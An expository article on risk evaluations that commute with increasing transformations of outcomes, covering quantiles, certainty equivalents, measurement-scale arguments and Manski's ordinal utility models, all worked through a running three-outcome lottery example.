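# Risk evaluations that commute with increasing transformations of outcomes

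## Distributions, quantiles and certainty equivalents

A risk evaluation is a rule that assigns a single number to an uncertain prospect. Examples include the mean, the median and Value-at-Risk, which banks use to report how much a trading position could lose. Economists, statisticians and actuaries have proposed many such rules. These rules disagree even on simple lotteries, so much of the theory consists of stating properties a good rule should have and proving which rules have them.

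Suppose we apply an increasing function to every outcome of a prospect, as a tax schedule turns gross income into net income. A risk evaluation commutes with increasing transformations if evaluating the transformed prospect gives the same result as applying the function to the evaluation of the original. The median has this property, but the mean does not. Stating the property exactly requires a few definitions from probability and decision theory.

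### A lottery and its distribution function

A ticket pays 0 with probability 0.3, 36 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.3. Its mean is 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 36 + 0.3 × 100 = 44.4. Its median is the outcome at which the total probability, added from the worst outcome upwards, first reaches one half. The total is 0.3 at 0 and 0.7 at 36, so the median is 36.

That running total is the distribution function F(x) = P(X ≤ x), where X is the random payout. It gives the probability of getting x or less. For this ticket, the graph of F is a staircase with height 0 below 0, 0.3 from 0 up to 36, 0.7 from 36 up to 100, and 1 from 100 onward. At each jump F takes the upper value, because "x or less" includes x itself. According to the University of Bath's *The Probability Integral Transform*, a distribution function never falls, is continuous from the right, and tends to 0 at the far left and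 to 1 at the far right.

Different random variables can share one distribution. Suppose ticket A pays 0 on faces 1 to 3 of a fair ten-sided die, 36 on faces 4 to 7 and 100 on faces 8 to 10, and ticket B pays the same amounts with the low and high faces swapped. The tickets pay differently on six of the ten faces but have the same F. An evaluation is law-invariant if it always gives the same number to two random variables with the same distribution. *Orlicz-Lorentz premia and distortion Haezendonck-Goovaerts risk measures* (2025) lists this among the desirable properties of a risk measure. *One axiom to rule them all* (Fadina, Liu and Wang, 2022) points out that decision theorists call a version of this idea "probabilistic sophistication".

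A law-invariant evaluation of a ticket alone cannot account for how its payouts coincide with the holder's other risks. A person who already stands to lose 100 on faces 1 to 3, for example, has good reason to prefer ticket B, which pays 100 on exactly those faces. Some rules that look statistical are not law-invariant. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) discusses one of them, the worst conditional expectation, which is (up to a minus sign) the lowest average payout over any event whose probability exceeds a fixed level. Its value can depend on the number of faces on the die even when the payout distribution stays the same. With the level at 0.3, the worst such event on a ten-sided die has four faces, three paying 0 and one paying 36, for an average of 9. On a hundred-sided die with the same payout probabilities, the worst event has 31 faces and the average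 is 36/31, or about 1.16.

### When one distribution is plainly better

Some distributions can be ranked without a theory of risk. One distribution first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every threshold, it gives at least as high a probability of exceeding that threshold. In terms of distribution functions, F dominates G when F(x) ≤ G(x) for every x. The lower curve is better because it puts less probability on outcomes of x or less. In the running lottery, moving 0.1 of probability from the outcome 0 to the outcome 36 changes the heights of the steps of its distribution function from 0.3, 0.7 and 1 to 0.2, 0.7 and 1, so the new lottery dominates the old.

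MIT's lecture notes *Stochastic Dominance* illustrate first-order stochastic dominance for continuous, strictly increasing distribution functions. If F dominates G and each payout x from G is replaced with F⁻¹(G(x)), the new payout is always at least x, and the new payouts have distribution F.

The notes also prove that F dominates G exactly when F is weakly preferred by everyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility and likes more money at least as well as less. In expected utility, the standard economic model of choice under risk, a person attaches a utility u(x) to each outcome and ranks lotteries by the mean of u(X). The top-up argument shows that dominance implies this preference. Conversely, if F does not dominate G, then F(x*) > G(x*) at some x*, and a person whose utility is 1 above x* and 0 otherwise strictly prefers G.

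Dominance leaves many pairs of distributions unranked. Against a sure payment of 36, the running lottery has the higher curve at 0 (0.3 against 0) and the lower curve at 36 (0.7 against 1), so neither dominates. An evaluation is monotone if it never gives a dominating distribution the smaller number. The mean and the median are both monotone. Mean minus variance penalises risk but is not monotone. A ticket paying 10 or 0 on a fair coin scores 5 − 25 = −20, below the score of 0 for having no ticket.

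### Left and right quantiles

The median is the quantile at level one half. For other levels p the idea is the same, to climb the staircase until it reaches height p and read off the position, but the word "reaches" hides a choice:

- the left quantile at level p is the smallest x with F(x) ≥ p;
- the right quantile at level p is the infimum of the x with F(x) > p, that is, the point beyond which the curve is strictly above p.

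The second definition uses an infimum because the set of such x need not have a smallest member. Left quantiles are defined for 0 < p ≤ 1 and right quantiles for 0 ≤ p < 1. If the payouts are bounded, the left quantile at level 1 is the largest possible payout and the right quantile at level 0 is the smallest.

The left and right quantiles at a given level usually agree, but they can differ where the distribution function is flat. For a fair coin that pays 0 or 100, the function jumps from 0 to one half at the outcome 0, stays flat until 100, and then jumps to 1. It first reaches one half at 0, the left median, and first exceeds one half at 100, the right median. Many textbooks instead report the midpoint, 50, which is a different rule from either. If the coin is even slightly biased, the two medians coincide because the flat stretch is no longer at one half.

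| Level p | Left quantile | Right quantile |
|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| exactly 0.3 | 0 | 36 |
| between 0.3 and 0.7 | 36 | 36 |
| exactly 0.7 | 36 | 100 |
| between 0.7 and 1 | 100 | 100 |

Acerbi and Tasche state that the left and right quantiles at level p coincide if and only if F takes the value p at no more than one point. They also cite a result showing that the sample quantile does not converge when this condition fails. For n tosses of the fair coin, for example, the sample median is the payout halfway up the sorted list. As n grows, it returns to both 0 and 100 infinitely often with probability one.

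### Certainty equivalents

The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure outcome that a person judges to be as good as the lottery. For the running lottery, it is 44.4 for someone who ranks lotteries by their mean and 36 for someone who ranks them by their median. For an expected-utility maximiser with u(x) = √x, the lottery has expected utility 0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.4, so the certainty equivalent is 5.4² = 29.16. In general, the expected-utility certainty equivalent is u⁻¹(E[u(X)]), where E denotes the mean. This formula averages the utilities of the outcomes and converts the result back to money.

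The numbers 5.4 and 29.16 represent the same preferences, but only 29.16 is in the units of the outcomes. In *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope*, Bellini and Liebrich (2026) say that an evaluation has "constancy" if it gives the number c to a sure payment of c. Mean utility lacks this property, since a sure 36 scores 6. When an evaluation has constancy, a lottery's score is its certainty equivalent. If the lottery scores 29.16, so does a sure 29.16, and a person who ranks by the score is indifferent between them.

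Not every preference has certainty equivalents. Suppose a person ranks lotteries by the median and breaks ties by the mean. The running lottery has median 36 and mean 44.4, so this person strictly prefers it to a sure 36 or any smaller sure amount. But the person prefers any sure amount above 36, even 36.01, to the lottery, because that amount has a higher median. No sure amount is therefore exactly as good as the lottery. For this reason, Fadina and colleagues separately assume in their result on preferences that certainty equivalents exist.

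### Relabelling the outcomes

Let f be a strictly increasing continuous function from the real line onto itself. Applying f to the payout turns X into f(X). For example, if f is the square root, extended to the whole line by f(x) = −√|x| for negative x, the payouts of the running lottery become 0, 6 and 10, with unchanged probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The new distribution function at y is F(f⁻¹(y)), because f(X) ≤ y exactly when X ≤ f⁻¹(y). On the graph, the steps keep their heights and order while the horizontal axis stretches in some places and shrinks in others.

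Chambers, Liu and Wang (2023), in *A duality between utility transforms and probability distortions*, call the map from the distribution of X to the distribution of u(X) a utility transform. They contrast it with a probability distortion, which replaces F(x) by d(F(x)), where d is increasing with d(0) = 0 and d(1) = 1. A distortion changes the heights of F but not the positions. With d(p) = p², the heights 0.3, 0.7 and 1 become 0.09, 0.49 and 1, so the outcomes are still 0, 36 and 100 but their probabilities are now 0.09, 0.40 and 0.51.

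A decreasing f would reverse good and bad outcomes. A function that is only weakly increasing can merge different outcomes. For example, capping every payout at 36 turns the running lottery into one that pays 0 with probability 0.3 and 36 with probability 0.7, and the original lottery can't be recovered from it. Chambers and colleagues allow weakly increasing functions, and mention sorting incomes into tax brackets as a case where merging is natural. A strictly increasing function from the real line onto itself keeps different outcomes distinct, and its inverse is a function of the same kind.

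### Distributions that approach a limit

Nobody knows a real distribution exactly, so it matters whether a small error in the distribution can cause a large error in the evaluation. The usual notion of closeness is weak convergence. A sequence of distribution functions Fₙ converges weakly to F if Fₙ(x) tends to F(x) at every x where F is continuous. Points where F jumps are exempt so that, for example, a sure payment of 1/n converges to a sure payment of 0, even though Fₙ(0) = 0 for every n while F(0) = 1. Weak convergence also applies to estimates from data, since, as Bellini and Liebrich note, the distribution of outcomes in a growing sample converges weakly to the true one with probability one.

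An evaluation is weakly continuous if its values converge whenever the distributions do. Semicontinuity is half of that. Write ρ for the evaluation. It is lower semicontinuous if ρ(F) is never above the lower limit (the liminf) of the values ρ(Fₙ), so that in the limit the evaluation may jump down but not up. It is upper semicontinuous if ρ(F) is never below the upper limit (the limsup), so that it may jump up but not down. Tilted coins supply an example of each jump:

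- A coin pays 100 with probability 1/2 − 1/n and 0 otherwise. The right median is 0 for every n and 100 in the limit, a jump up, so the right median is not lower semicontinuous. (Chambers and colleagues use this coin with a prize of 1.)
- A coin pays 100 with probability 1/2 + 1/n and 0 otherwise. The left median is 100 for every n and 0 in the limit, a jump down, so the left median is not upper semicontinuous.

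### Gains and losses

Outcomes here are gains, so more is better, unless stated otherwise. Much of the literature instead uses positive numbers for losses, as insurance mathematicians and regulators usually do. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), for example, publishes bank capital rules that define Value-at-Risk as the worst expected loss over a given horizon at a given confidence level. Despite the word "expected", Value-at-Risk is a quantile of the loss, not an average.

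Acerbi and Tasche express the Value-at-Risk of a position at level p as minus the right quantile of its gain at level p, which equals the left quantile of its loss at level 1 − p. The right quantile becomes a left quantile because changing the sign reverses the axis, so the right end of a flat stretch of the distribution function becomes its left end.

The choice between the left and right quantiles can change Value-at-Risk a good deal. Suppose someone buys the running lottery for 50, so that the net gain is −50, −14 or 50. At p = 0.2 both quantiles of the gain are −50 and Value-at-Risk is 50. At p = 0.3 the right quantile is −14 and Value-at-Risk is 14, but a regulator using the left quantile would require 50 for the same position. Expected Shortfall averages the losses over the worst fraction p of cases instead of using a single quantile. At p = 0.5 it is (0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 14)/0.5 = 35.6,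 while Value-at-Risk is 14.

Negating an evaluation swaps upper and lower semicontinuity. If an evaluation of gains can only jump up in the limit, its negative can only jump down. A proof that a measure of losses is lower semicontinuous therefore also proves that the matching evaluation of gains is upper semicontinuous.

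## What the invariance requirement says, and the case for it

The running lottery pays 0, 36 or 100, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Taking the square root of every payout lowers the median from 36 to 6, which is the square root of 36. The mean falls from 44.4 to 5.4, but the square root of 44.4 is about 6.66. So the median of the transformed lottery equals the transformed median of the original, but the mean doesn't have this property. Economists call the median's property ordinal covariance, and some use it as an axiom for evaluating risk.

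### The exact statement

Let f be a strictly increasing continuous function from the real line onto itself, and call any such f a relabelling. An evaluation ρ is ordinally covariant if

ρ(f(X)) = f(ρ(X))

for every random payout X and every relabelling f. Bellini and Liebrich describe this as a very strong property, one that covers nonlinear functions as well as linear ones.

Every left or right quantile has the property. A relabelling moves the steps of the distribution function sideways without changing their heights, so the total probability still first reaches one half at the same step, and a median of 36 becomes f(36). Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, proved that under two further conditions only quantiles have the property. The textbook convention of reporting the midpoint when the left and right medians differ breaks it.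 A fair coin that pays 0 or 100 has midpoint 50. After taking square roots, it pays 0 or 10 and has midpoint 5, but the property requires the square root of 50, which is about 7.07.

The requirement covers only continuous functions because, as Fadina and colleagues show, no law-invariant evaluation can commute with every increasing function if the functions may jump. A small variant of their argument extends this to strictly increasing functions. Let X be uniform between 0 and 100, and let r be its value under some law-invariant evaluation. Let f add 1 to every outcome of r or more, and let g add 1 only to outcomes strictly above r. The payouts f(X) and g(X) differ only when X is exactly r, which has probability zero, so they have the same distribution and must have the same value. But commuting with f makes that value r + 1, and commuting with g makes it r.

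### Law invariance and changes of unit

Neither ordinal covariance nor law invariance implies the other. The mean is law-invariant but not ordinally covariant. On the ten-sided die from the previous section, the rule "report whatever the ticket pays on face 1" is ordinally covariant, since relabelling the payouts relabels the one on face 1 in the same way. But it is not law-invariant, because it gives 0 to ticket A and 100 to ticket B, although their distributions are identical.

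Ordinal covariance is also a much stronger requirement than independence from the unit of account. Changing currency multiplies every payout by a positive constant, and a fixed fee or bonus shifts every payout by the same amount. The mean commutes with both. At an exchange rate of 2, the lottery pays 0, 72 or 200, and its mean is 88.8, twice 44.4. But the mean generally does not commute with functions that stretch one part of the scale more than another, such as the square root or an income tax with more than one rate.

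### Rankings that reverse

Under such a function the mean can reverse the order of two prospects. Compare the running lottery with a sure payment of 40, before and after taking square roots of all payouts:

| Evaluation | Running lottery | Sure 40 | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, original payouts | 44.4 | 40 | lottery |
| Mean, square roots | 5.4 | 6.32 | sure payment |
| Median, original payouts | 36 | 40 | sure payment |
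| Median, square roots | 6 | 6.32 | sure payment |

An evaluation is ranking-invariant if this never happens, that is, if whenever ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y), we also have ρ(f(X)) ≤ ρ(f(Y)) for every relabelling f. The inverse of a relabelling is also a relabelling, so the converse holds too, and relabelling preserves both strict preferences and ties. Candeal and Induráin (2015), in *Comparison meaningful operators and ordinal invariant preferences*, call an evaluation with this property "comparison meaningful".

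Ordinal covariance implies ranking invariance. If ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y), then f(ρ(X)) ≤ f(ρ(Y)) because f is increasing, so ρ(f(X)) ≤ ρ(f(Y)) by covariance.

A ranking-invariant rule need not be covariant. A rule that assigns 7 to every lottery is ranking-invariant, because all lotteries tie before and after any relabelling, but it is not covariant, because adding 1 to every payout would have to raise its value to 8. Twice the median is a less trivial example. It ranks lotteries exactly as the median does, but it gives the running lottery 72, and when each payout is replaced by its square root it gives 12, whereas covariance would require the square root of 72, about 8.49. Minus the median is also ranking-invariant, even though it ranks less money above more.

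### From rankings to values

One extra condition closes the gap. The previous section introduced constancy, the property that a sure payment of c has value c. Candeal and Induráin prove that a ranking-invariant evaluation with constancy is ordinally covariant. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Let c = ρ(X). By constancy a sure c also has value c, so X and the sure c are tied.
2. Ranking invariance preserves ties, so f(X) and the sure payment f(c) are tied as well.
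3. By constancy the sure payment f(c) has value f(c).
4. Therefore ρ(f(X)) = f(c) = f(ρ(X)).

The constant rule, twice the median and minus the median all violate constancy, so the lemma does not apply to them. Candeal and Induráin also show that a ranking-invariant evaluation is either constant or a strictly monotone function of an ordinally covariant one, provided the evaluation is continuous in the sense that small changes to all payouts change it only slightly.

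A rule that satisfies constancy therefore fails covariance exactly when some increasing transformation reverses one of its rankings or breaks a tie. For example, the running lottery and a sure payment of 44.4 have the same mean. After taking square roots of the outcomes, the lottery's mean is 5.4 and the sure payment's is 6.66, so they are no longer tied.

### The argument from scales of measurement

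Why should anybody want a ranking to survive every relabelling? The usual reason comes from the theory of measurement. Length in inches and length in centimetres are equally legitimate, to take the example in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), and the functions that lead from one legitimate representation to another are the admissible transformations of the scale. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, used these transformations to classify scales:

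- On a ratio scale, such as length, one may only multiply by a positive constant.
- On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, one may also add a constant.
- On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, any order-preserving function will do.

Stevens then asked which statistics are invariant under the transformations. The case at the median stays at the median under every order-preserving function, while a case at the mean stays there only under linear ones. The psychologist Duncan Luce drew the practical lesson that if an admissible transformation alters what a statistic means, conclusions based on that statistic depend on an arbitrary choice of representation. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) quote this passage in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* in order to dispute it.

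Applied to risky prospects, the argument for ordinal covariance has three premises:

- Probabilities are meaningful numbers.
- The evaluation is a value on the same scale as the outcomes.
- The outcomes carry no information beyond their order.

If only the order of outcomes is meaningful, the numbers that label them are arbitrary, so the ranking of prospects should not change when an increasing transformation relabels the outcomes. If the evaluation is on the same scale as the outcomes, it assigns a constant prospect the value of its outcome (constancy). By the lemma, constancy and ranking invariance together imply that the evaluation commutes with increasing transformations (covariance). If probabilities are also meaningful, it is reasonable to evaluate a prospect by its distribution alone (law invariance).

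### Are probabilities meaningful numbers?

Finding the median of the running lottery requires adding 0.3 and 0.4 and checking that the sum exceeds one half, which would be impossible if the probabilities were only labels such as "unlikely" and "fairly likely". So the argument uses full arithmetic on the probabilities but none on the payouts.

Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, builds a theory of choice on this asymmetry. Her decision maker has subjective probabilities for events and ranks actions by a fixed quantile of the resulting distribution. She proves that for any quantile level strictly between 0 and 1, the decision maker's choices determine those probabilities uniquely, even though each choice compares only a single quantile.

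The requirement still needs a defence for assuming that a person knows all the probabilities but nothing about how much outcomes matter. Liu, Mao and Wang (2024), in *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing*, point out that in financial practice nobody knows the true probability for certain, and that banks and insurers often disagree about the probability of a given loss. One defence is that probabilities often have a public basis, such as the faces of a die or an insurer's record of past claims, whereas nobody has a comparable way to count units of satisfaction. This works for dice and motor insurance, but much less well for a one-off decision such as whether to change careers.

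### Is the value on the outcomes' own scale?

Chambers (2007), in *Ordinal aggregation and quantiles*, motivates this premise from welfare economics. He combines people's utilities into one social utility and requires it to have the same units as theirs. A similar condition is natural enough for risk. A bank's capital requirement is in euros because its losses are, and the typical grade on a course should itself be a grade.

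But a ranking doesn't need units. Someone who ranks lotteries by mean square root can score the running lottery at 5.4 or convert that score to a certainty equivalent of 29.16, and will make the same choices either way. Luce's general principle, as Candeal and Induráin state it, requires only that admissible changes to the inputs produce admissible changes to the output, and twice the median satisfies this requirement.

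Requiring the value to be on the outcomes' own scale is therefore a convention, though not a very restrictive one. Liu and colleagues consider any ranking of bounded payouts that some numerical score represents and that places a sure 1 above a sure 0. They prove that the ranking is invariant under all increasing continuous functions exactly when some evaluation that commutes with all those functions represents it. For such an invariant ranking, the requirement only picks one of the many scores that represent it. The requirement does exclude rankings that no score represents. One example ranks tickets by their payouts on face 1 of the die, breaks ties by face 2, and so on through all ten faces. Every relabelling of the payouts preserves this lexicographic order, but, as Candeal and Induráin note, no single number per ticket can represent it.

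### Do the outcomes carry only order?

Some outcomes have an order but no natural numerical scale. Rostek's examples are careers, A–F grades and online ratings. Suppose one course leads to an A with probability 0.4 and a C with probability 0.6, and another leads to a B for certain. With 4, 3 and 2 points for A, B and C, the first course averages 2.8 and the second 3. With 4, 2.5 and 2 points, the first still averages 2.8 but the second averages 2.5. Both point systems preserve the order of the grades, so which course has the higher mean depends on the choice of points. The median grade is C for the first course and B for the second under any point system that preserves the order.

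The argument also applies to money when utilities are unknown. Rostek observes that a person with full information about outcomes might still want a choice that is robust to her own utility function. An adviser to a large and varied population might be willing to assume only that people prefer more to less.

Chambers and colleagues give a related example about income tax. An economist sees the distribution of a person's gross income but not the tax schedule or the person's credits and dues. The economist also has a model of how the person distorts probabilities, and wants it to give the correct distorted distribution of net income under any schedule. Suppose the tax exempts the first 20 and takes half of the rest, so that the running lottery pays 0, 28 or 60 after tax. Under the distortion d(p) = p² from the previous section, the probabilities become 0.09, 0.40 and 0.51, whether the economist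 distorts before or after applying the tax. The order doesn't matter for quantiles either. Taxing the median gross income of 36 gives 28, which is the median net income. But taxing the mean gross income of 44.4 gives 32.2, while the mean net income is 29.2.

Chambers and colleagues apply the example only to the step that turns one distribution into another, and they say explicitly that the final decision may depend on the tax. Suppose the person ranks prospects by the mean of the distorted distribution. Before tax, the lottery scores 65.4 and beats a sure income of 65. After tax, it scores 41.8 and loses to the sure income, which is now 42.5. This reversal is coherent because the tax takes 40 from the top prize and only 8 from the middle one, which makes the gamble less attractive.

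In rankings of how well off the members of a society are, *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel 2023) distinguishes changes to the numbers that represent people's welfare from changes to the welfare itself. A ranking should obviously stay the same when only the numbers change. Requiring it to stay the same when welfare changes is a substantive ethical demand, and Nebel argues that this demand does not follow from welfare being merely ordinal. One of his counterexamples is a rule that first counts the people above a particular level of welfare and then breaks ties by looking at the worst off. This rule uses only comparisons of higher and lower. He compares it to a rock collector who wants only specimens above a certain hardness.

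A debtor who must repay 30 tomorrow ranks prospects by the probability of having at least 30. A sure payment of 35 scores 1, and the lottery from the running example scores 0.7. If every payout is halved, the sure payment becomes 17.5 and scores 0, while the lottery can still pay 50 and scores 0.3. If the halving is a change of currency, the debt halves too and the original ranking stands. If half the money has disappeared, the debt is still 30 and the ranking should change. The debtor's ranking is therefore not invariant, even though it never uses the size of a gap between outcomes. So the premise that outcomes carry only order is not enough to justify invariance. We must also assume that no particular outcome is special, as 30 is for the debtor.

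Nebel argues that rankings without special levels are simpler and don't depend on facts that might be undetectable. He considers this a general reason, though not a decisive one, to prefer invariant rankings when other things are equal. It has little force in the debtor's case, where the special level is written in a contract.

Money raises a more direct difficulty because it has a meaningful unit. Stevens lists counting pennies among the ratio scales, whose only admissible transformation is multiplication by a constant. This allows changes of currency but not logarithms. Taken literally, then, the measurement argument requires only that an evaluation of money commute with exchange rates, which the mean already does. Limiting the requirement to realistic transformations isn't an easy compromise either, because Chambers shows in *Quantiles and Medians* that his characterisations of quantiles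 still hold when it covers only increasing concave functions, such as after-tax income under a tax whose marginal rate never falls.

A defender of invariance can answer that the relevant scale is the worth of money to a person, not money itself, and that we know only how this worth orders amounts of money. That is close to true for someone advising a varied population, but it usually overstates an individual's ignorance, since people tend to know something about how much the gaps matter to them. If 0 has utility 0, 100 has utility 1 and 36 has utility v, the running lottery has mean utility 0.4v + 0.3, which exceeds v exactly when v is below one half. So to choose between the lottery and a sure 36, an expected-utility maximiser needs to know only whether the step from 0 to 36 matters more or less than the step from 36 to 100. The median ties the two options whatever the answer is, and it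 favours a sure 37 over the lottery even for a patient who needs 100 for an operation and has little use for less.

Velleman and Wilkinson report an old complaint by the statistician John Tukey that Stevens's scale types are absolute, so data that fall slightly short of an interval scale are treated as merely ordinal. Stevens partly conceded the point, allowing that means of ordinal data often lead to fruitful results, with an error that depends on how unequal the steps of the scale are. Velleman and Wilkinson also cite Louis Guttman's view that the right statistic depends on the question and on the consequences of being wrong. For example, if an insurer sells 10,000 independent copies of the running lottery, the total payout will be about 444,000, and the mean is the right basis for the price whatever anyone's utility function may be.

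This doesn't justify using the mean for grades, because we don't know the size of the gaps between them. Rostek similarly recommends quantiles when only the ranking of outcomes is informative, and advises against them when the spread of outcomes is a concern.

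## How the requirement relates to utility functions

Relabelling the payouts of a lottery affects an expected-utility maximiser in the same way as changing her utility function. An ordinally covariant rule therefore has to give an answer that doesn't depend on which increasing utility function a person has.

### Relabelling as a change of utility

Let u be a strictly increasing continuous utility function, and write c_u(X) = u⁻¹(E[u(X)]) for the certainty equivalent of X under u. Let f be a relabelling, and let v(x) = u(f(x)), the function that relabels an outcome and then takes its utility. Then

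c_u(f(X)) = f(c_v(X)).

Since v applies f and then u, its inverse is v⁻¹(y) = f⁻¹(u⁻¹(y)). Hence c_v(X) = f⁻¹(u⁻¹(E[u(f(X))])) = f⁻¹(c_u(f(X))). Applying f to both sides gives the identity f(c_v(X)) = c_u(f(X)).

The running lottery pays 0, 36 or 100 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If u is linear utility and f is the square root, then v is square-root utility. The left side is the mean of the relabelled payouts 0, 6 and 10, which is 5.4. The certainty equivalent under v is 29.16, so the right side is its square root, which is also 5.4.

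A person with linear utility who receives the square roots of payouts makes the same choices as a person with square-root utility who receives the payouts themselves. This explains the reversal in the previous section, where the mean favoured the lottery over a sure 40 until we took square roots. With the original payouts, the person with linear utility values the lottery at 44.4 and the person with square-root utility values it at 29.16, so only the first prefers it to a sure 40.

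Covariance requires f(c_u(X)), but the identity gives f(c_v(X)). These agree for every lottery only when u and v give the same certainty equivalents, which can happen for a single f. *Invariant Utility Functions and Certain Equivalent Transformations* starts from a given transformation and finds the utility functions whose certainty equivalents follow it. For linear utility, Bellini and Liebrich show that the only transformations that qualify are ax + b with a > 0. A later section covers the other cases.

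Expected utility cannot meet the requirement for every f at once. On bounded payouts, u(f(x)) can have the shape of any strictly increasing continuous function, so an expected-utility ranking of two lotteries holds under every f only if people with every such utility function agree on it. By the dominance result in the first section, they agree only when one lottery first-order stochastically dominates the other.

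### Undoing the utility function

We can replace the mean in the formula for c_u with any other evaluation ρ, treat u as a relabelling of outcomes, and ask whether u⁻¹(ρ(u(X))) depends on u.

The value u⁻¹(ρ(u(X))) is independent of u exactly when ρ is ordinally covariant. If ρ is covariant, then ρ(u(X)) = u(ρ(X)), and applying u⁻¹ gives ρ(X). Conversely, if the value is the same for every u, it must equal the value for u(x) = x, which is ρ(X). So u⁻¹(ρ(u(X))) = ρ(X), and applying u to both sides gives covariance.

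| Utility of x, for x ≥ 0 | Answer using the mean | Answer using the median |
|---|---|---|
| √x | 29.16 | 36 |
| x | 44.4 | 36 |
| x² | 59.3 | 36 |
| x³ | 68.3 | 36 |

More extreme utility functions push the mean-based answer further in either direction. Every amount c strictly between 0 and 100 is the certainty equivalent of the running lottery for some increasing utility function. Set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, so that the lottery's expected utility is 0.4u(36) + 0.3. For c below 36, choose u(36) = 0.6 and u(c) = 0.54. For c above 36, choose u(36) = 0.4 and u(c) = 0.46. For c = 36, choose u(36) = 0.5. An adviser who knows only that her client maximises expected utility and prefers more money to less can therefore conclude only that the ticket is worth between 0 and 100.

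The median gives a single answer, but by the calculation in the previous section, an expected-utility maximiser agrees with it only if her utility of 36 is halfway between her utilities of 0 and 100.

### What a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures

When choices involve no risk, utility numbers only need to rank outcomes correctly. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, notes that any monotonic transformation of such a function works equally well. Under risk, expected utility needs a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which is derived from a person's answers to questions about gambles. For example, the person might be asked what chance p of winning 100, and otherwise nothing, is exactly as good as a sure 36.

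Abbas uses the term preference probability for the p at which a person is indifferent between a sure 36 and a gamble that gives 100 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, p is the utility of 36, which is 0.6 for a person with square-root utility and 0.36 for a person with linear utility. Multiplying u by a positive constant or adding a constant does not change p, because p is the ratio of u(36) − u(0) to u(100) − u(0). These positive affine changes are the only ones that preserve all preference probabilities. Squaring the square-root utilities preserves their order but makes them linear, which changes p from 0.6 to 0.36.

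Expected utility uses p directly. If a person is indifferent between 36 and a ticket with chance p of 100, we can substitute that ticket for the middle prize. The running lottery then becomes a ticket with chance 0.3 + 0.4p of winning 100 and otherwise nothing. That chance is its expected utility:

- For square-root utility it is 0.54, which is below the 0.6 for a sure 36, so the person takes the sure payment.
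- For linear utility it is 0.444, which is above 0.36, so the person takes the lottery.

The two people rank all sure amounts identically but choose differently, so a rule that depends only on the order of the amounts cannot reproduce both choices.

Abbas lists five rules that together imply expected utility, and asks anyone who would rather minimise something like Value-at-Risk which of the rules they would like to violate. Maximising the median violates at least two. One rule requires a preference probability for every outcome between two others, meaning a chance of the better outcome, with the worse one otherwise, that is exactly as good as the middle outcome for sure. But a ticket that pays 100 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a left median of 0 when p is at most one half and 100 when p is larger, so no p makes it exactly as good as a sure 36. Another rule requires a higher chance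 of the better prize to be preferred, but the median ranks a 60% chance of 100 equal to a 90% chance.

### Manski's two ordinal models

The economist Charles Manski asked whether any sensible model of choice under risk makes predictions that depend only on the order of utilities. He studied two models in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, which appeared first as a working paper (Manski, 1986) and then as a journal article (Manski, 1988).

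In the quantile utility model, a person picks a level α between 0 and 1 and maximises the α-quantile of her utility. Manski proves that her ranking stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation m of utility, because the quantile of m(u) is m applied to the quantile of u.

His statement is slightly too broad because it allows m to jump. A sure 50 ties with a lottery uniform between 0 and 100, since both have a left median of 50. If m adds 1 to every outcome of 50 or more, the sure 50 becomes 51 but the lottery's left median stays at 50, which breaks the tie. The result holds for continuous m. Fadina and colleagues show that left quantiles also commute with increasing functions that jump, provided the function's value at each jump is its limit from below.

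In the utility mass model, a person maximises the probability that utility exceeds a fixed threshold τ. The debtor in the previous section nearly fits this model. Manski credits the idea to the statistician Harald Cramér (1930), and reports Kenneth Arrow's remark that it is formally a kind of expected utility, in which an outcome counts as 1 if its utility exceeds τ and 0 otherwise.

Although this two-valued function has no inverse, the relabelling identity carries over to it if we compare rankings instead of certainty equivalents. Relabelling the payouts by f has the same effect as replacing τ by f⁻¹(τ). With τ = 30, the running lottery scores 0.7 and a sure 40 scores 1. After we take square roots of the payouts, both score 0, as they would with the original payouts and a threshold of 900. Changing the threshold to √30 ≈ 5.48 as well restores the original scores. Manski's invariance result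 for utility mass accordingly transforms τ along with utility.

Whether utility mass counts as ordinal therefore depends on whether τ is transformed along with the outcomes. The debtor's threshold of 30 changes when the currency changes, but not when half the money disappears. Even when τ is transformed too, utility mass isn't ordinally covariant, because its value is a probability and stays at 0.7 when the outcomes change. It takes an outcome and returns a probability, the reverse of a quantile.

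Both models leave many ties, and Manski suggests breaking them with a sequence of quantiles or thresholds. Suppose a person compares medians first and then 0.8-quantiles if the medians tie. Like the person in the first section who breaks median ties by the mean, she has no certainty equivalent for the running lottery, so no covariant evaluation represents her ranking, even though every relabelling preserves it.

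### Where the attitude to risk goes

An expected-utility maximiser's attitude to risk depends on the curvature of u, which relabelling outcomes can change in any direction. Manski instead uses a comparison that relabelling preserves, calling one lottery riskier than another if its distribution function crosses the other's exactly once, from above. The running lottery is riskier than a sure 36 in this sense. Relabelling can move the crossing to a different outcome but can't remove it.

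With this definition, the level α measures how much risk a quantile maximiser will accept. Using left quantiles:

- for α up to 0.3 she prefers the sure 36 to the lottery;
- for α above 0.3 and up to 0.7 she is indifferent;
- for α above 0.7 she prefers the lottery.

These ranges are the same whether the payouts are measured in money, square roots of money or any other scale that preserves their order. Manski doesn't claim that such a model should replace expected utility. He describes quantile utility, utility mass and expected utility as three tightly specified models, each of which helps explain a possible kind of rational behaviour.

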